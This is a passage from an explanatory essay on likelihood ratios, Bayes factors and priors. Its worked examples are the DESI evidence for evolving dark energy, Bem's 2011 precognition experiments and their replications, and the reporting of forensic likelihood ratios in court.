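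The DESI team combined these measurements with the cosmic microwave background and with type Ia supernovae, exploding stars that reach nearly the same peak brightness, so fainter ones are further away. Lodha, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Extended Dark Energy analysis using DESI DR2 BAO measurements*, report that changing dark energy fit the combined data better than constant dark energy by 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on which of three supernova catalogues the team used. In the best fits, w is above −1 today but was below −1 in the distant past.

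In simple theories where dark energy is a single field, w cannot cross −1 in this way, which is a reason to give the result a low prior. But the formula for w is only a convenient approximation, and Lodha and colleagues warn that the crossing may come from the formula. They also tried four other two-parameter formulas. Three fitted about as well and one somewhat worse, so the preference for change doesn't depend much on the choice of formula.

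### From 4.2 sigma to 36,000 to 1

The team measures the improvement in fit by the change in χ² (chi-squared), which is twice the natural logarithm of the best-fit likelihood ratio. With the supernova catalogue DES-SN5YR, the change is 21.0, so the best-fit likelihood ratio is exp(21.0/2), or about 36,000 to 1.

The number of sigma comes from the p-value, the chance that the rival would fit at least this much better if dark energy were really constant. A standard large-sample approximation, Wilks' theorem, says that with two extra parameters the chance of an improvement of x or more is exp(−x/2). This is exactly the reciprocal of the best-fit ratio. The p-value is therefore about 1 in 36,000, or 4.2 sigma. (Working backwards from the rounded figure of 4.2 sigma gives 37,000.)

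The best-fit likelihood ratio matches the reciprocal of the p-value only when the rival theory has two extra parameters. OPERA's 6-sigma result involved one extra parameter, and its best-fit ratio was 66 million, while the reciprocal of its p-value was about 500 million.

Ong, Yallup and Handley (2026), in *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded*, tested the approximation on the DESI measurements alone. They simulated a million data sets with constant dark energy and found a p-value of 0.066. Wilks' theorem gives 0.093, so the approximation was slightly too cautious in this case. Repeating the test with the microwave background included would take too much computing.

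Ong and colleagues then calculated Bayes factors for the same combinations of data. The best-fit ratios below follow from the DESI team's changes in χ²:

| Data | Significance | Best-fit ratio for change | Bayes factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DESI alone | 1.7 sigma | 10 | 4.3 for constant |
| DESI and microwave background | 3.1 sigma | 520 | 1.8 for constant |
| Both, with Pantheon+ supernovae | 2.8 sigma | 210 | 5.5 for constant |
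| Both, with Union3 supernovae | 3.8 sigma | 6,000 | 3.9 for change |
| Both, with DES-SN5YR supernovae | 4.2 sigma | 36,000 | 28 for change |

A cosmologist who started with odds of 1 to 10 in favor of changing dark energy would end with a probability of about 74% using the Bayes factor in the last row, or 99.97% using the best-fit ratio.

### What a wider prior costs

The two ratios differ because the Bayes factor averages the likelihood over the parameter prior, as it did for the adjustable theory of Mercury's orbit. Ong and colleagues used the DESI team's ranges, with all values of w₀ from −3 to 1 and wₐ from −3 to 2 equally probable beforehand, and most of those values fit the data very poorly.

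The effect of the range is easy to calculate in an example with one parameter and invented figures. Suppose w never changes but might differ from −1, and astronomers measure it as −0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The result is 3 sigma from −1, so the best-fit ratio is exp(3²/2), or about 90, in favour of a value other than −1.

Now suppose that every value from −1.5 to −0.5 was equally probable beforehand. The average likelihood over this range is the area under the likelihood curve divided by the range's width, which is 1. For a normal curve, the area is 0.05 × √(2π), or 0.125, times the peak height. The Bayes factor is therefore 90 × 0.125, or about 11 in favour of a different value.

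A range from −6 to 4 is ten times as wide. The area under the curve is the same, because the added values have almost no likelihood, so the average likelihood falls to a tenth and the Bayes factor drops to 1.1. A range of width 100 gives about 9 to 1 in favour of −1. The measurement, the best-fit ratio and the p-value are the same in all three cases.

*Does DESI prefer Damped Oscillating Dark Energy over Cosmological constant?* (2026) gives the general rule for uniform priors, which is to divide the total likelihood by the volume of the prior. It also notes that, as an exception, widening a parameter's range does not lower the result if the added values predict the data as well as the old ones did.

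With two parameters, making both ranges ten times as wide divides the changing model's average likelihood by 100. Layton, Hall and Robertson (2026) checked this arithmetic with real data in *Exploring the Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy with the Jeffreys prior*. Using the DES-SN5YR supernovae and ranges of −2 to 0 for w₀ and −2 to 2 for wₐ, they found a Bayes factor of about 38 in favour of changing dark energy. When they halved both ranges, which leaves a quarter of the area, the changing model's average likelihood shifted by a factor of 3.9.

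A narrower prior can raise the Bayes factor only up to a limit. Ong and colleagues convert Bayes factors into sigma with a formula that limits the Bayes factor for a given p-value p to 1/(−e × p × ln p), where e is about 2.718. The limit holds for a wide class of priors, but not for one concentrated on the best fit after seeing the data. It is about 1,300 to 1 at 4.2 sigma and about 30 to 1 at 3.1 sigma. So a reader who disagrees with Ong and colleagues' prior ranges could reasonably defend a Bayes factor well above 28, but not 36,000.

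### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

More precise measurements can have the same effect as a wider prior. In the one-parameter example, if the range stays at −1.5 to −0.5 but an experiment ten times as precise measures w as −0.985 with an error of 0.005, the difference from −1 is still 3 sigma. The p-value is still about 1 in 370 and the best-fit ratio is still 90, but the Bayes factor falls from 11 to 1.1. If the precision improves tenfold again and the result is −0.9985, also 3 sigma from −1, the Bayes factor is about 9 to 1 in favour of exactly −1.

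A significance test can reject a precise hypothesis while the Bayes factor supports it, which statisticians call the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. The two results don't contradict each other, because the test measures only how badly the precise hypothesis fits the data, while the Bayes factor compares its fit with the rival's. A measured value of −0.9985 is a little surprising if w is exactly −1, but it is more surprising if w could have been anything from −1.5 to −0.5, because very few values in that range are so close to −1.

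Ong and colleagues think the paradox explains why their results differ from the DESI team's. They admit that statisticians have argued about it for over 70 years without resolving it, and that each side uses it against the other. They support the Bayes factor by noting, as Lyons did, that a p-value doesn't account for the rival theory's predictions. They also call the Bayes factor's dependence on the prior "a useful safeguard" against false discoveries, which is the purpose of the five-sigma rule in particle physics.

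The dependence on the prior's width is a safeguard only if that width reflects what somebody thought possible; otherwise, the extra caution is arbitrary.

### Are the ranges arbitrary?

In the DESI team's own Bayesian comparison, Lodha and colleagues found a Bayes factor of about 130 in favour of changing dark energy with the DES-SN5YR supernovae. With Union3 it was about 21 in favour of change, and with Pantheon+ about 1.9 in favour of constant dark energy. The first two results favour change about five times as strongly as Ong and colleagues' results, although both teams used the same ranges for w₀ and wₐ. The teams used different versions of the microwave-background data, which probably explains part of the gap.

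Lodha and colleagues concede that physics doesn't determine their prior ranges, because the formula for w doesn't come from a physical theory. They also concede that with a wide enough prior, the comparison would favour constant dark energy whichever supernovae they used. But with DES-SN5YR, both ranges would have to be more than ten times as wide, and they expect most people to find such a prior unreasonable.

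This is a good reply for the factor of 130, but a weaker one for the other results. By the same arithmetic, Ong and colleagues' factor of 28 falls to about 1 if both ranges are about five times as wide, and the DESI team's own factor of 21 for Union3 does so with slightly less widening. Without supernova data, even a modest change in the ranges matters. Ong and colleagues found odds of 1.8 to 1 in favour of constant dark energy, while Layton and colleagues, using narrower ranges, found almost exactly even odds.

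*Did DESI DR2 truly reveal dynamical dark energy?* (Wang and Mota, 2025) uses much wider ranges, letting w₀ vary from −15 to 20 and wₐ from −30 to 10. Excluding values that would make dark energy too important in the early universe, these ranges cover about 60 times the area that the DESI team allowed. Using them would reduce the factor of 130 to about 2 and turn the factor of 28 into about 2 to 1 in favor of constant dark energy. Such wide ranges are sensible for Wang and Mota's purpose, which was to show everything that each data set permits by itself, but they would be a poor choice for a Bayes factor because nobody seriously expected w₀ to be 20.

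Popovic, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program*, answer the objection differently, saying that astronomy can supply reasonable limits, for example by ruling out values that make the universe younger than its oldest stars. They add that if the data decisively favour one model, the exact widths of the allowed ranges won't affect the outcome. That is true, but the widths often do affect it, so the present data are not decisive.

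Layton and colleagues looked for a less arbitrary prior and chose one that Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1946. It gives more probability to parameter values where a small change would alter the predicted data more. With this prior, rewriting the model in terms of different parameters doesn't change the answer. The estimates of w₀ and wₐ hardly changed, but the factor of 38 in favour of changing dark energy became a factor of about 250 in favour of constant dark energy.

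The reversal is less damaging to changing dark energy than it looks. For these data, Jeffreys's rule favours values near w₀ = 0 and wₐ = 0, where dark energy would thin out like ordinary matter and the expansion would not accelerate. Few cosmologists thought that likely, so the 250 is evidence against an implausible version of changing dark energy. Layton and colleagues say that their result doesn't rule out changing dark energy and that their prior isn't the only correct one. They conclude that nobody should quote a Bayes factor for dark energy without its prior.

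Authors can also help readers replace the prior. If the prior is uniform and the data rule out the values near its edges, the Bayes factor is inversely proportional to the prior's area. A reader of Ong and colleagues who would halve both ranges can therefore multiply the Bayes factor of 28 by four to get about 110, and one who would double them can divide by four to get 7. Their companion letter, *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy* (2026), recommends quoting the betting odds and letting readers decide whether to take the bet, which readers can do properly only if they also know the ranges.

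### Recalibrating the supernovae

The strongest support for changing dark energy came from DES-SN5YR, which combines about 1,600 mostly distant supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey with about 200 nearby ones from older surveys. The test compares the brightness of near and distant supernovae, so a mismatch between telescopes can look like changing dark energy. The cosmologist George Efstathiou pointed out that the surveys had to agree to within 0.01 magnitudes, or about 1% in brightness.

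Popovic and colleagues checked the calibration using white dwarf stars, whose light astronomers can model accurately. They also replaced a rough formula for how dust reddens light, and fixed an input file in which someone had rounded a weight of 0.33 to 0.3. The rounding had made the calibration uncertainty about 20% too small. Like the OPERA team, they did not look at the final result until the analysis had passed its checks.

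With the recalibrated catalogue, DES-Dovekie, the preference for changing dark energy fell from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma, which lowers the best-fit likelihood ratio from about 36,000 to about 730. Ong and colleagues' Bayes factor went from 28 in favour of changing dark energy to 1.35 in favour of constant dark energy, which is no real preference for either.

Their analysis also suggests that the original catalogue had favoured changing dark energy because that model's extra parameters could absorb a disagreement between the supernovae and the DESI measurements. If dark energy is constant, the two disagreed by 2.95 sigma. Ong and colleagues had made 248 such comparisons, and expected chance alone to produce about one disagreement above 2.88 sigma. The recalibration reduced the disagreement between the supernovae and DESI to 1.96 sigma.

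As in the OPERA case, the chance of an error in the measurements limits how large a likelihood ratio the data can support. A cosmologist who thought there was a one in ten chance of a misleading calibration error should not have let these supernovae shift the odds by much more than a factor of ten.

Some Bayesian support for changing dark energy still remains after the recalibration. Popovic and colleagues found odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of change with the new catalogue, and Layton and colleagues found 1.4 to 1 in favour with their uniform prior. Compared with Popovic and colleagues, Ong and colleagues used broader priors and different microwave-background data. None of the three results reaches 8 to 1, Royall's threshold for moderately strong evidence.

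### Analyses since March 2026

In April 2025 Gu, Wang and colleagues, a group within the DESI collaboration, considered it implausible in *Dynamical Dark Energy in light of the DESI DR2 Baryonic Acoustic Oscillations* that future surveys would restore support for constant dark energy. Results since March 2026 make that judgment look overconfident, but they have not settled whether dark energy is constant.

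The largest new supernova catalogue, published in September 2026, combines 2,884 supernovae from Pantheon+ and the recalibrated Dark Energy Survey data. *Supernovae Unite* (2026) finds a preference for changing dark energy of 3.1 or 3.3 sigma, depending on how the best fit is defined, but the Bayes factor shows only a weak preference. The two kinds of ratio therefore still differ, even with more data.

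Corrections to the supernova data don't always favour constant dark energy. Supernovae in high-mass galaxies differ slightly in brightness from those in low-mass ones, so astronomers adjust for galaxy mass. A companion paper on these masses, also titled *Supernovae Unite* (2026), reports that updating them for the Pantheon+ catalogue raises the preference for changing dark energy by about 0.6 sigma.

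*The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) compares two analyses of the Planck satellite's microwave-background measurements and finds that the newer one weakens the case for changing dark energy.

*Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) finds that adding information about how galaxies cluster in groups of three moves the results towards constant dark energy. The paper uses an approximate score in place of a full Bayes factor, and this score showed a "strong" preference for changing dark energy. An earlier full calculation on similar data had found even odds. The paper suggests that the approximate score may penalise the two extra parameters too lightly.

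In *Early against Late*, Zapata, Carrion and Garcia-Arroyo (2026) tested two kinds of change, one in the early universe and one in recent times. The Bayes factors weakened the reported preferences for change by an amount that depended on when the change supposedly happened.

Cosmologists still disagree about what to believe. *Dark energy could be fading*, a November magazine article (Schilling, 2026), quotes Catherine Heymans of the University of Edinburgh, who is "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. Less than a month earlier, Layton and colleagues, also at Edinburgh, had published their factor of 250 in favor of constant dark energy. The two positions are compatible, since someone can reject Jeffreys's rule as a description of what dark energy might have done, or start with a high theory prior for change.

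## The precognition experiments of 2011

In 2011 the social psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments in which future events seemed to influence what people did beforehand. Most academic psychologists doubt that such precognition exists, and some call it impossible. Two teams then calculated Bayes factors from Bem's results. One found a combined factor of 13,669 to 1 in favour of precognition. The other found mostly weak evidence, some of it against precognition, and gave an example of a prior probability for precognition so low that even a factor of 13,669 to 1 would still leave it very improbable.

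### Nine experiments in reverse order

In *Feeling the Future*, Bem (2011) tested familiar psychological effects with the order of events reversed. In Experiment 1, 100 Cornell students saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the picture and its side only after each guess. The students were right 53.1% of the time when the picture was erotic and 49.8% when it was not.

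The other experiments were less obviously tests of precognition. Practising words normally helps people remember them later. Bem reversed the order, giving students a surprise recall test on 48 words before they practised 24 of them, which the computer picked at random. The students recalled slightly more of the words they later practised than of the others. In another task, students chose between two similar pictures, and the computer then flashed one of them several times, too briefly for them to notice. Repeated exposure usually dulls strong reactions, so Bem expected students to prefer the picture that was about to flash if both were unpleasant, and to avoid it if both were erotic.

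Eight of the nine experiments gave a significant result at the usual 5% level in one-sided tests. In *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) calculated a Bayes factor for each of the ten main tests. The last column of the table gives these factors for or against precognition.

| Experiment | Students | Result | Bayes factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
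| 1. Guess which curtain hides an erotic picture | 100 | 53.1% correct | 1.6 for |
| 2. Choose between mirror images, one of which brings an unpleasant flash | 150 | 51.7% avoided it | 1.1 for |
| 3. Judge a picture before a matching or clashing word appears | 100 | 15.0 ms faster if the word would match | 1.8 for |
| 4. Repeat of 3 | 100 | 16.5 ms faster | 1.7 against |
| 5. Choose between unpleasant pictures before one flashes repeatedly | 100 | 53.1% chose that one | 1.1 against |
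| 6. Repeat of 5 | 150 | 51.8% chose that one | 3.1 against |
| 6. The same with erotic pictures | same 150 | 48.2% chose that one | 3.5 against |
| 7. Choose between milder pictures before one appears ten times | 200 | 49.1% chose that one | 7.6 against |
| 8. Recall words before practising half of them | 100 | recall score 2.27% above zero | 2.1 against |
| 9. Repeat of 8 with more practice | 50 | recall score 4.21% above zero | 5.9 for |

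### Two parameter priors

Calculating these Bayes factors requires a parameter prior for how large the effect would be if precognition were real. Psychologists often measure this as an effect size, the average departure from chance divided by the standard deviation of the participants' scores. The average effect size in Bem's experiments was 0.22. Wagenmakers and colleagues used a standard Cauchy curve, a common default, as their prior because they did not feel qualified to make more specific assumptions about precognition. They did not combine their ten Bayes factors. Multiplying them gives about 19 to 1 against precognition, although two of the ten come from the same students.

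Bem, Utts and Johnson (2011), in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, objected that the default curve puts 57% of its probability on effect sizes of 0.8 or more, and 6% on sizes above 10. Effect sizes in psychology are typically between 0.2 and 0.3. Bem and his colleagues instead used a normal curve centred on zero, with 90% of its probability between −0.5 and 0.5, and multiplied the nine resulting factors to get 13,669. A Cauchy curve scaled to the same range gave 1,964.

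The choice of parameter prior therefore changed the combined ratio by a factor of about 250,000, for the same reason that wide ranges penalised changing dark energy. Bem, Utts and Johnson have the better argument, and a calculation by their opponents supports them. Wagenmakers and colleagues imagined a gambler who could foresee red or black at roulette 53.1% of the time. Starting with €100 and betting €10 a spin, the gambler would have a 48.6% chance of reaching €1 million before going broke. Casinos still make profits, which is a good reason to doubt precognition and to expect any real effect to be small. The default curve instead gave large effects a high probability.

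The figure of 13,669 depends on other choices too. Multiplying nine separate factors assumes that knowing the size of the effect in one experiment doesn't help predict its size in another, so the penalty for flexibility applies nine times. If all the effects were the same size, the same normal curve would give a ratio in the tens of millions. Allowing only effects in the predicted direction would nearly double each factor, which could multiply the product by up to 512 (2⁹).

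These figures all assume that Bem chose his analyses before seeing the data. Wagenmakers and colleagues doubted this. Experiment 1 also used neutral, negative, positive and romantic pictures, and they suspected that Bem would have offered a different explanation if any of those had succeeded. If the results for the five kinds of picture were independent, the chance that at least one would reach Bem's p-value of 0.01 by luck would be about 5%. They also quoted Bem's earlier advice to authors: "Go on a fishing expedition for something—anything—interesting."

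Bem's paper names the erotic pictures as the main test, and Bem, Utts and Johnson point out that four of the nine experiments repeated others in the set. Neither point rules out unreported choices within each experiment. Bayesian Spectacles' *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* quotes a further answer on the ratio, in which Wagenmakers and colleagues maintained that their arguments still held.

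### The same ratio with different priors

Wagenmakers and colleagues gave several reasons for assigning precognition a low prior probability. Nobody knows of a mechanism by which the future could affect the brain, and nobody has collected the $1 million prize offered for a paranormal performance under controlled conditions. They set the prior at 10⁻²⁰ "for illustrative purposes".

Suppose that Victor adopts this prior and that Ruth starts with odds of 1 to 100. Both accept the ratio of 13,669.

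- Ruth's odds become 13,669/100, or about 137 to 1 in favour of precognition, a probability of 99.3%.
- Victor's odds become 13,669/10²⁰, or roughly 1 to 10¹⁶, so he is still practically certain that precognition does not exist.

Ruth's odds were 10¹⁸ times Victor's both before and after the evidence. In log odds, both have moved by 41 decibels and remain 180 decibels apart. In percentages, the evidence seems to have increased their disagreement, because they began about one percentage point apart and are now 99 points apart.

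Reporting the ratio helped to show what the disagreement was about. Readers could not tell from Bem's combined p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ whether a sceptic doubted the size of the effect, the conduct of the experiments or precognition itself. Once the Bayes factors and their parameter priors were in print, readers could see that the two teams expected different effect sizes. They could also see that Victor and Ruth would still disagree if that question were settled, because their theory priors would still differ. Earlier effect sizes are evidence about how large an effect to expect, preregistered experiments can address doubts about conduct, and physics and casino profits bear on whether precognition exists.

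The likelihood ratio does not show that Victor's prior is wrong. But a prior of 10⁻²⁰ is hard to defend as anyone's real opinion, as was a prior of 10⁻⁵⁰ for faster-than-light neutrinos.

### When evidence brings people together

With enough evidence, Victor and Ruth can agree in practice, even if the gap in their log odds never closes. Wagenmakers and colleagues calculated that about 2,000 participants who performed like those in Experiment 1 would produce a Bayes factor of 10²⁴. If the experiment were flawless, Victor's odds would then be 10,000 to 1 in favour of precognition and Ruth's would be 10²² to 1. Their odds would still differ by a factor of 10¹⁸, but both probabilities would be at least 99.99%.

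The philosopher James Hawthorne discusses the general result in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic*. If scientists keep running tests for which rival hypotheses predict different results, the odds against the true hypothesis will very probably shrink towards zero, though an unlucky run of data could prevent this.

The number of guesses needed to overcome a prior depends on how much the hypotheses' predictions differ. A hit rate of 53.1% is so close to 50% that each guess provides only 0.0028 bits of evidence on average. Victor's prior of 10⁻²⁰ amounts to 66 bits against precognition, so he would need about 24,000 guesses at that rate to reach even odds.

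The result also has conditions, including Cromwell's rule, which requires a nonzero prior. In a survey of American college professors that Bem cites, 34% of the psychologists called psi (telepathy, precognition and similar phenomena) impossible. If they meant it literally, their prior was zero and no experiment could change their minds.

People must also agree on the likelihoods. Hawthorne argues that if two scientists disagree significantly about how probable a hypothesis makes some important evidence, they must understand the hypothesis differently. The two teams in 2011 disagreed in this way, because one took "precognition exists" to allow enormous effects and the other took it to mean small ones.

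The decision to run a particular test must not itself be strong evidence for either hypothesis, and Hawthorne thinks it very implausible that it would be. But psychology has a troublesome version of this problem, because when experimenters choose which analysis to report after seeing the data, their choice depends on the outcome.

Finally, the rival theories must make different predictions, unlike Einstein's and Lorentz's. If someone believes that precognition disappears whenever sceptics watch, their theory predicts the same results as chance in every carefully monitored experiment, so no number of such experiments could change their odds between precognition and chance.

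### When the same report drives people apart

Victor and Ruth have so far agreed about how well Bem ran the experiments. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued in *Probability Theory* (2003) that people who trust a source to different degrees can disagree more after hearing the same report, even if they all reason correctly.

Suppose Ruth thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that Bem's methods were biased enough to produce such results without precognition, and Victor puts that chance at one in ten. Either biased methods or real precognition would make the results 13,669 times as probable as luck would. As in the neutrino case, the chance of a fault limits the ratio, but here the limit differs between readers. Ruth's odds on precognition rise by a factor of about 920, to 9 to 1 in favour. Victor's rise by a factor of only ten, to 1 in 10¹⁹. Her odds were 10¹⁸ times his before the report and are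 now nearly 10²⁰ times his. Victor is now more than 99.9% sure that the methods were biased, while Ruth puts the chance at 9%.

The same report can even move two people's opinions in opposite directions. Suppose Ruth and Victor both give a new experiment a 50% chance of having succeeded, and a magazine then announces that it did. If Ruth thinks the magazine gets such stories right 90% of the time, she should now be 90% sure of the success. If Victor thinks it gets them wrong 80% of the time, he should be only 20% sure. His confidence falls because he considers the magazine less accurate than a coin toss. If he thought it was only as accurate as a coin toss, his opinion would not change.

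Bem anticipated part of this problem. He conceded that someone with a low prior might reasonably suspect a hidden flaw in a complicated experiment or an unfamiliar analysis before believing in precognition, so he used simple procedures and familiar tests. But readers can't tell from a simple test how many analyses a researcher tried. Replication Index's *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018) blames the results on questionable research practices and calls for the journal to withdraw the paper.

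More evidence from a source people distrust does little to persuade them. Wagenmakers and colleagues quote George Price, who wrote in 1955 that he would not be impressed by 1,000 experiments with total odds of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 and wanted "just one good experiment".

### The attempts to repeat the results

The first replications found no effect. *Failing the Future* (Ritchie, Wiseman and French, 2012) reported three preregistered repeats of the recall experiment, with 150 participants in all. *Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016) then pooled 90 experiments from 33 laboratories. According to a summary page, also titled *Feeling the Future*, the average effect size was 0.09 and the Bayes factor was 5.1 billion in favour of precognition, or 3,853 for the independent replications alone. The pooled experiments could share the biases that critics saw in the original nine. If so,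 adding more of them would raise the Bayes factor without making it more trustworthy.

*A preregistered multi-lab replication of Maier et al. (2014, Exp. 4)* tested a related claim, that people avoid unpleasant pictures before a computer selects them, in a larger sample of 2,004 participants. It reports, however, a Bayes factor of 4.38 against the effect.

The Transparent Psi Project came closer to what Price had asked for. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) describes how a panel that included Bem agreed on a design for repeating Experiment 1. Fifteen of its members accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 rejected it. Before data collection began, the panel approved the analysis and a written conclusion for every possible outcome. This helped meet Hawthorne's condition about likelihoods, because both sides had committed to what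 each result would mean.

Ten laboratories took part. Experimenters had to submit a video of a practice session before starting, and the organisers rejected 20 of the 47 videos. The software sent each guess straight to a public archive that recorded any later change, and outside auditors checked the procedures. The team planned to stop only at fixed points, and only if four statistical tests all supported the same conclusion. At the first of these points, 2,115 participants had made 37,836 guesses about erotic pictures and been right 49.89% of the time.

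Kekecs and colleagues report that this hit rate is 72 times as probable under chance as under precognition. We get the same figure from the totals if we use the parameter prior that Bem, Utts and Johnson proposed in 2011, converted from effect sizes to hit rates. If every hit rate from 50% to 100% were equally probable under precognition, the factor would be about 210.

Plain likelihood ratios show which versions of precognition the experiment ruled out. The result favours a hit rate of exactly 50% over 53.1% by about 10³⁴ to 1, and over 51% by about 10,000 to 1. It favours 50% over 50.2% by only 1.9 to 1, so a very small effect could still exist. Kekecs and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that precognition might depend on unidentified conditions.

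They also tested the idea that some people have a talent for precognition while others reliably guess wrong, so the two groups cancel out. If so, people who did well on the odd-numbered trials should also have done well on the even-numbered ones. The correlation between scores on the two sets of trials was 0.026, which is indistinguishable from zero.

*Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 26,483 participants in total. The hit rate in the first was 49.48%, slightly below chance. In the second, designed to confirm this result, it was 49.65% over 127,000 trials, which favours a rate of 49.48% over 50% by about 11 to 1. In the third, it was 50.07% over 217,800 trials, which favours 50% by about 3 million to 1. Walleczek and colleagues have not identified the cause of the low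 rate in the second study, but they consider a statistical fluke or a flaw in the method more plausible than precognition.

These replications should affect Ruth and Victor differently. If Ruth ignored the possibility of bias, she would divide her odds of 137 to 1 by the Transparent Psi Project's factor of 72 and still favour precognition by 1.9 to 1. If she allows a one in 1,000 chance that Bem's methods were biased, the same factor lowers her probability of precognition from 90% to 11% and raises her probability of bias from 9% to 83%. This calculation assumes that Bem's nine results are either all valid or all invalid, as Bem, Utts and Johnson did in theirs. Ruth's small initial doubt about the methods now matters a great deal, because bias explains both the original success and the later failure. Victor's probability of precognition was already low and changes little, so the two are now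 much closer in percentage terms.

### Whether to publish a prior with the ratio

If a report gives only a ratio, readers may mistake it for a probability. Someone who reads that "the result is 72 times as probable under chance" can easily conclude that there is one chance in 73 that precognition is real, which is correct only if they gave precognition even odds beforehand.

Publishing a prior for the theory and the resulting posterior prevents this mistake by showing readers that the evidence is only part of the calculation. It also makes authors state how much evidence would change their minds. An author who gives a prior of 10⁻²⁰, for example, accepts that a likelihood ratio of a million would not be enough.

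The argument against including a prior is that it makes the authors' opinion part of the result. An anonymous reviewer of the 2011 reply complained that Bayesian analyses are "inherently subjective" and asked how psychologists could agree on priors. Bem, Utts and Johnson answered that all statistical models involve judgement, and that an explicit prior lets readers reject a conclusion if they reject the assumption behind it.

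That is a good answer for the parameter prior, which authors should always publish, as the dark energy results showed. The theory prior is different because the ratio can be calculated without it, and it can be a distraction, as it was in the 2011 exchange. Wagenmakers and colleagues had said that they were not trying to quantify their real beliefs and that their Bayes factors did not depend on the 10⁻²⁰, but Bem, Utts and Johnson still described it as a formal expression of their critics' scepticism.

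Leaving out the theory prior doesn't guarantee neutrality either. Bem, Utts and Johnson also reported a probability of 0.000073 that there was no effect in any of the nine experiments. This figure assumes even odds beforehand, which few psychologists would have accepted. A reader who misses that assumption will think the data alone made precognition 99.99% certain.

Authors can avoid most of these problems by reporting the likelihood ratio as the result and then applying it to at least two priors for the theory that real readers might hold, without endorsing any of them. After the Transparent Psi Project, a reader who began at even odds should give precognition in this task a probability of about 1.4%, and one who began at odds of 1 to 100 should give it about 0.014%.

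## Likelihood ratios in court

Many professional bodies advise forensic scientists to report a likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to the court. But in controlled experiments, people given such ratios usually adjust their beliefs far less than Bayes' rule requires, and some treat weak evidence of guilt as evidence of innocence.

### The expert's job and the court's

The expert says how much more probable the findings are if the suspect is the source of a trace than if someone else is. The judge or jury, who also hear about alibis, witnesses and motives, decide how probable it is that the suspect is the source.

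Suppose police find blood on a broken window, and its DNA profile matches a suspect's. About one person in a million has this profile. A match is certain if the blood is his and has a one-in-a-million chance if it came from an unrelated stranger, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 million.

If five million other people could have left the blood and nothing else singles out the suspect, the prior odds that it is his are 1 to 5 million. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of one million gives posterior odds of 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%. Counting people gives the same answer, because about five of the five million others should also have the profile, making the suspect one of about six people who match. If other evidence had already narrowed the search to him and 100 others, the posterior odds would be 10,000 to 1 in favor of the blood being his.

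A careless expert or lawyer might say "it is a million times more likely that the blood came from the suspect than from someone else". This mistake, called transposing the conditional or the prosecutor's fallacy, treats the likelihood ratio as the posterior odds, which is correct only if the prior odds were even. In the first case above, it turns a probability of 17% into 99.9999%.

Even the correct posterior odds are not the odds of guilt, because the suspect may have cut himself on the window a week before the burglary. The laboratory may also have made a mistake, and *Lay understanding of forensic statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015) gives a formula that allows for this. If the laboratory has a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting a match, the ratio drops from 1 million to about 999. A possible fault put the same kind of cap on the neutrino result. The odds for the suspect with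 100 rivals then fall to about 10 to 1, from 10,000 to 1.

### The European guideline

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes published a guideline for evaluative forensic reports in 2015. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) says the guideline is meant for nearly sixty laboratories and the Dutch institute had used likelihood ratios in all its departments since 2010.

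Under the ENFSI (2015) guideline, experts must evaluate their findings against at least two competing propositions, usually the prosecution's account and the defence's. If nobody can formulate an alternative, the experts must state that they cannot assess the value of the findings. They must not transpose the conditional, which means treating the probability of the findings given a proposition as the probability of the proposition given the findings. They should choose propositions that matter in the case, not ones that produce the largest ratio.

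The same evidence can favour the prosecution or the defence, depending on which propositions are compared. ENFSI gives the example of two rare fibres on a victim that match a suspect's jacket. The fibres may be strong evidence that the jacket was their source, but if the jacket sheds heavily, a struggle should have left many more. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of finding about two fibres is one in 100 after a struggle and one in 10 after sharing a sofa. The likelihood ratio is then 10 to 1 in favour of the shared sofa.

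When a case depends on what somebody did, and not just on the source of a trace, experts should estimate the probabilities of the possible findings before they examine anything. If an expert already knows the result, a colleague who has not seen it can make the estimates. This serves the same purpose as preregistration in psychology.

Experts may report the ratio as a number, in words or both, but they must work out the ratio first and then choose the words. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, set out two versions of a verbal scale based on the guideline:

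| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first hypothesis over the second | How probable the findings are under the first hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 2 | none for either | about as probable as under the second |
| 2 to 10 | weak | slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | moderate | more probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | moderately strong | appreciably more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | strong | much more probable |
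| 10,000 to 1 million | very strong | far more probable |
| 1 million or more | extremely strong | exceedingly more probable |

The boundaries are arbitrary. Royall called a ratio of 8 moderately strong evidence and 32 strong, but on this scale 8 is weak and 32 is moderate. In 1987, according to SWGDAM, a US working group on DNA methods, the forensic scientist Ian Evett suggested a scale with only four levels. Morrison and colleagues also argue that the "support" wording does not express a likelihood ratio, because it doesn't mention how probable the findings are under each hypothesis.

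### Whose ratio is it?

In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016), Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, object to having the expert supply the likelihood ratio and the juror supply the prior odds. They draw on a scheme that Dennis Lindley published in 1977, in which a juror multiplies her own prior odds by her own likelihood ratio. If she uses the expert's ratio instead, she is combining her beliefs with the expert's, and Bayes' rule doesn't tell her to do that.

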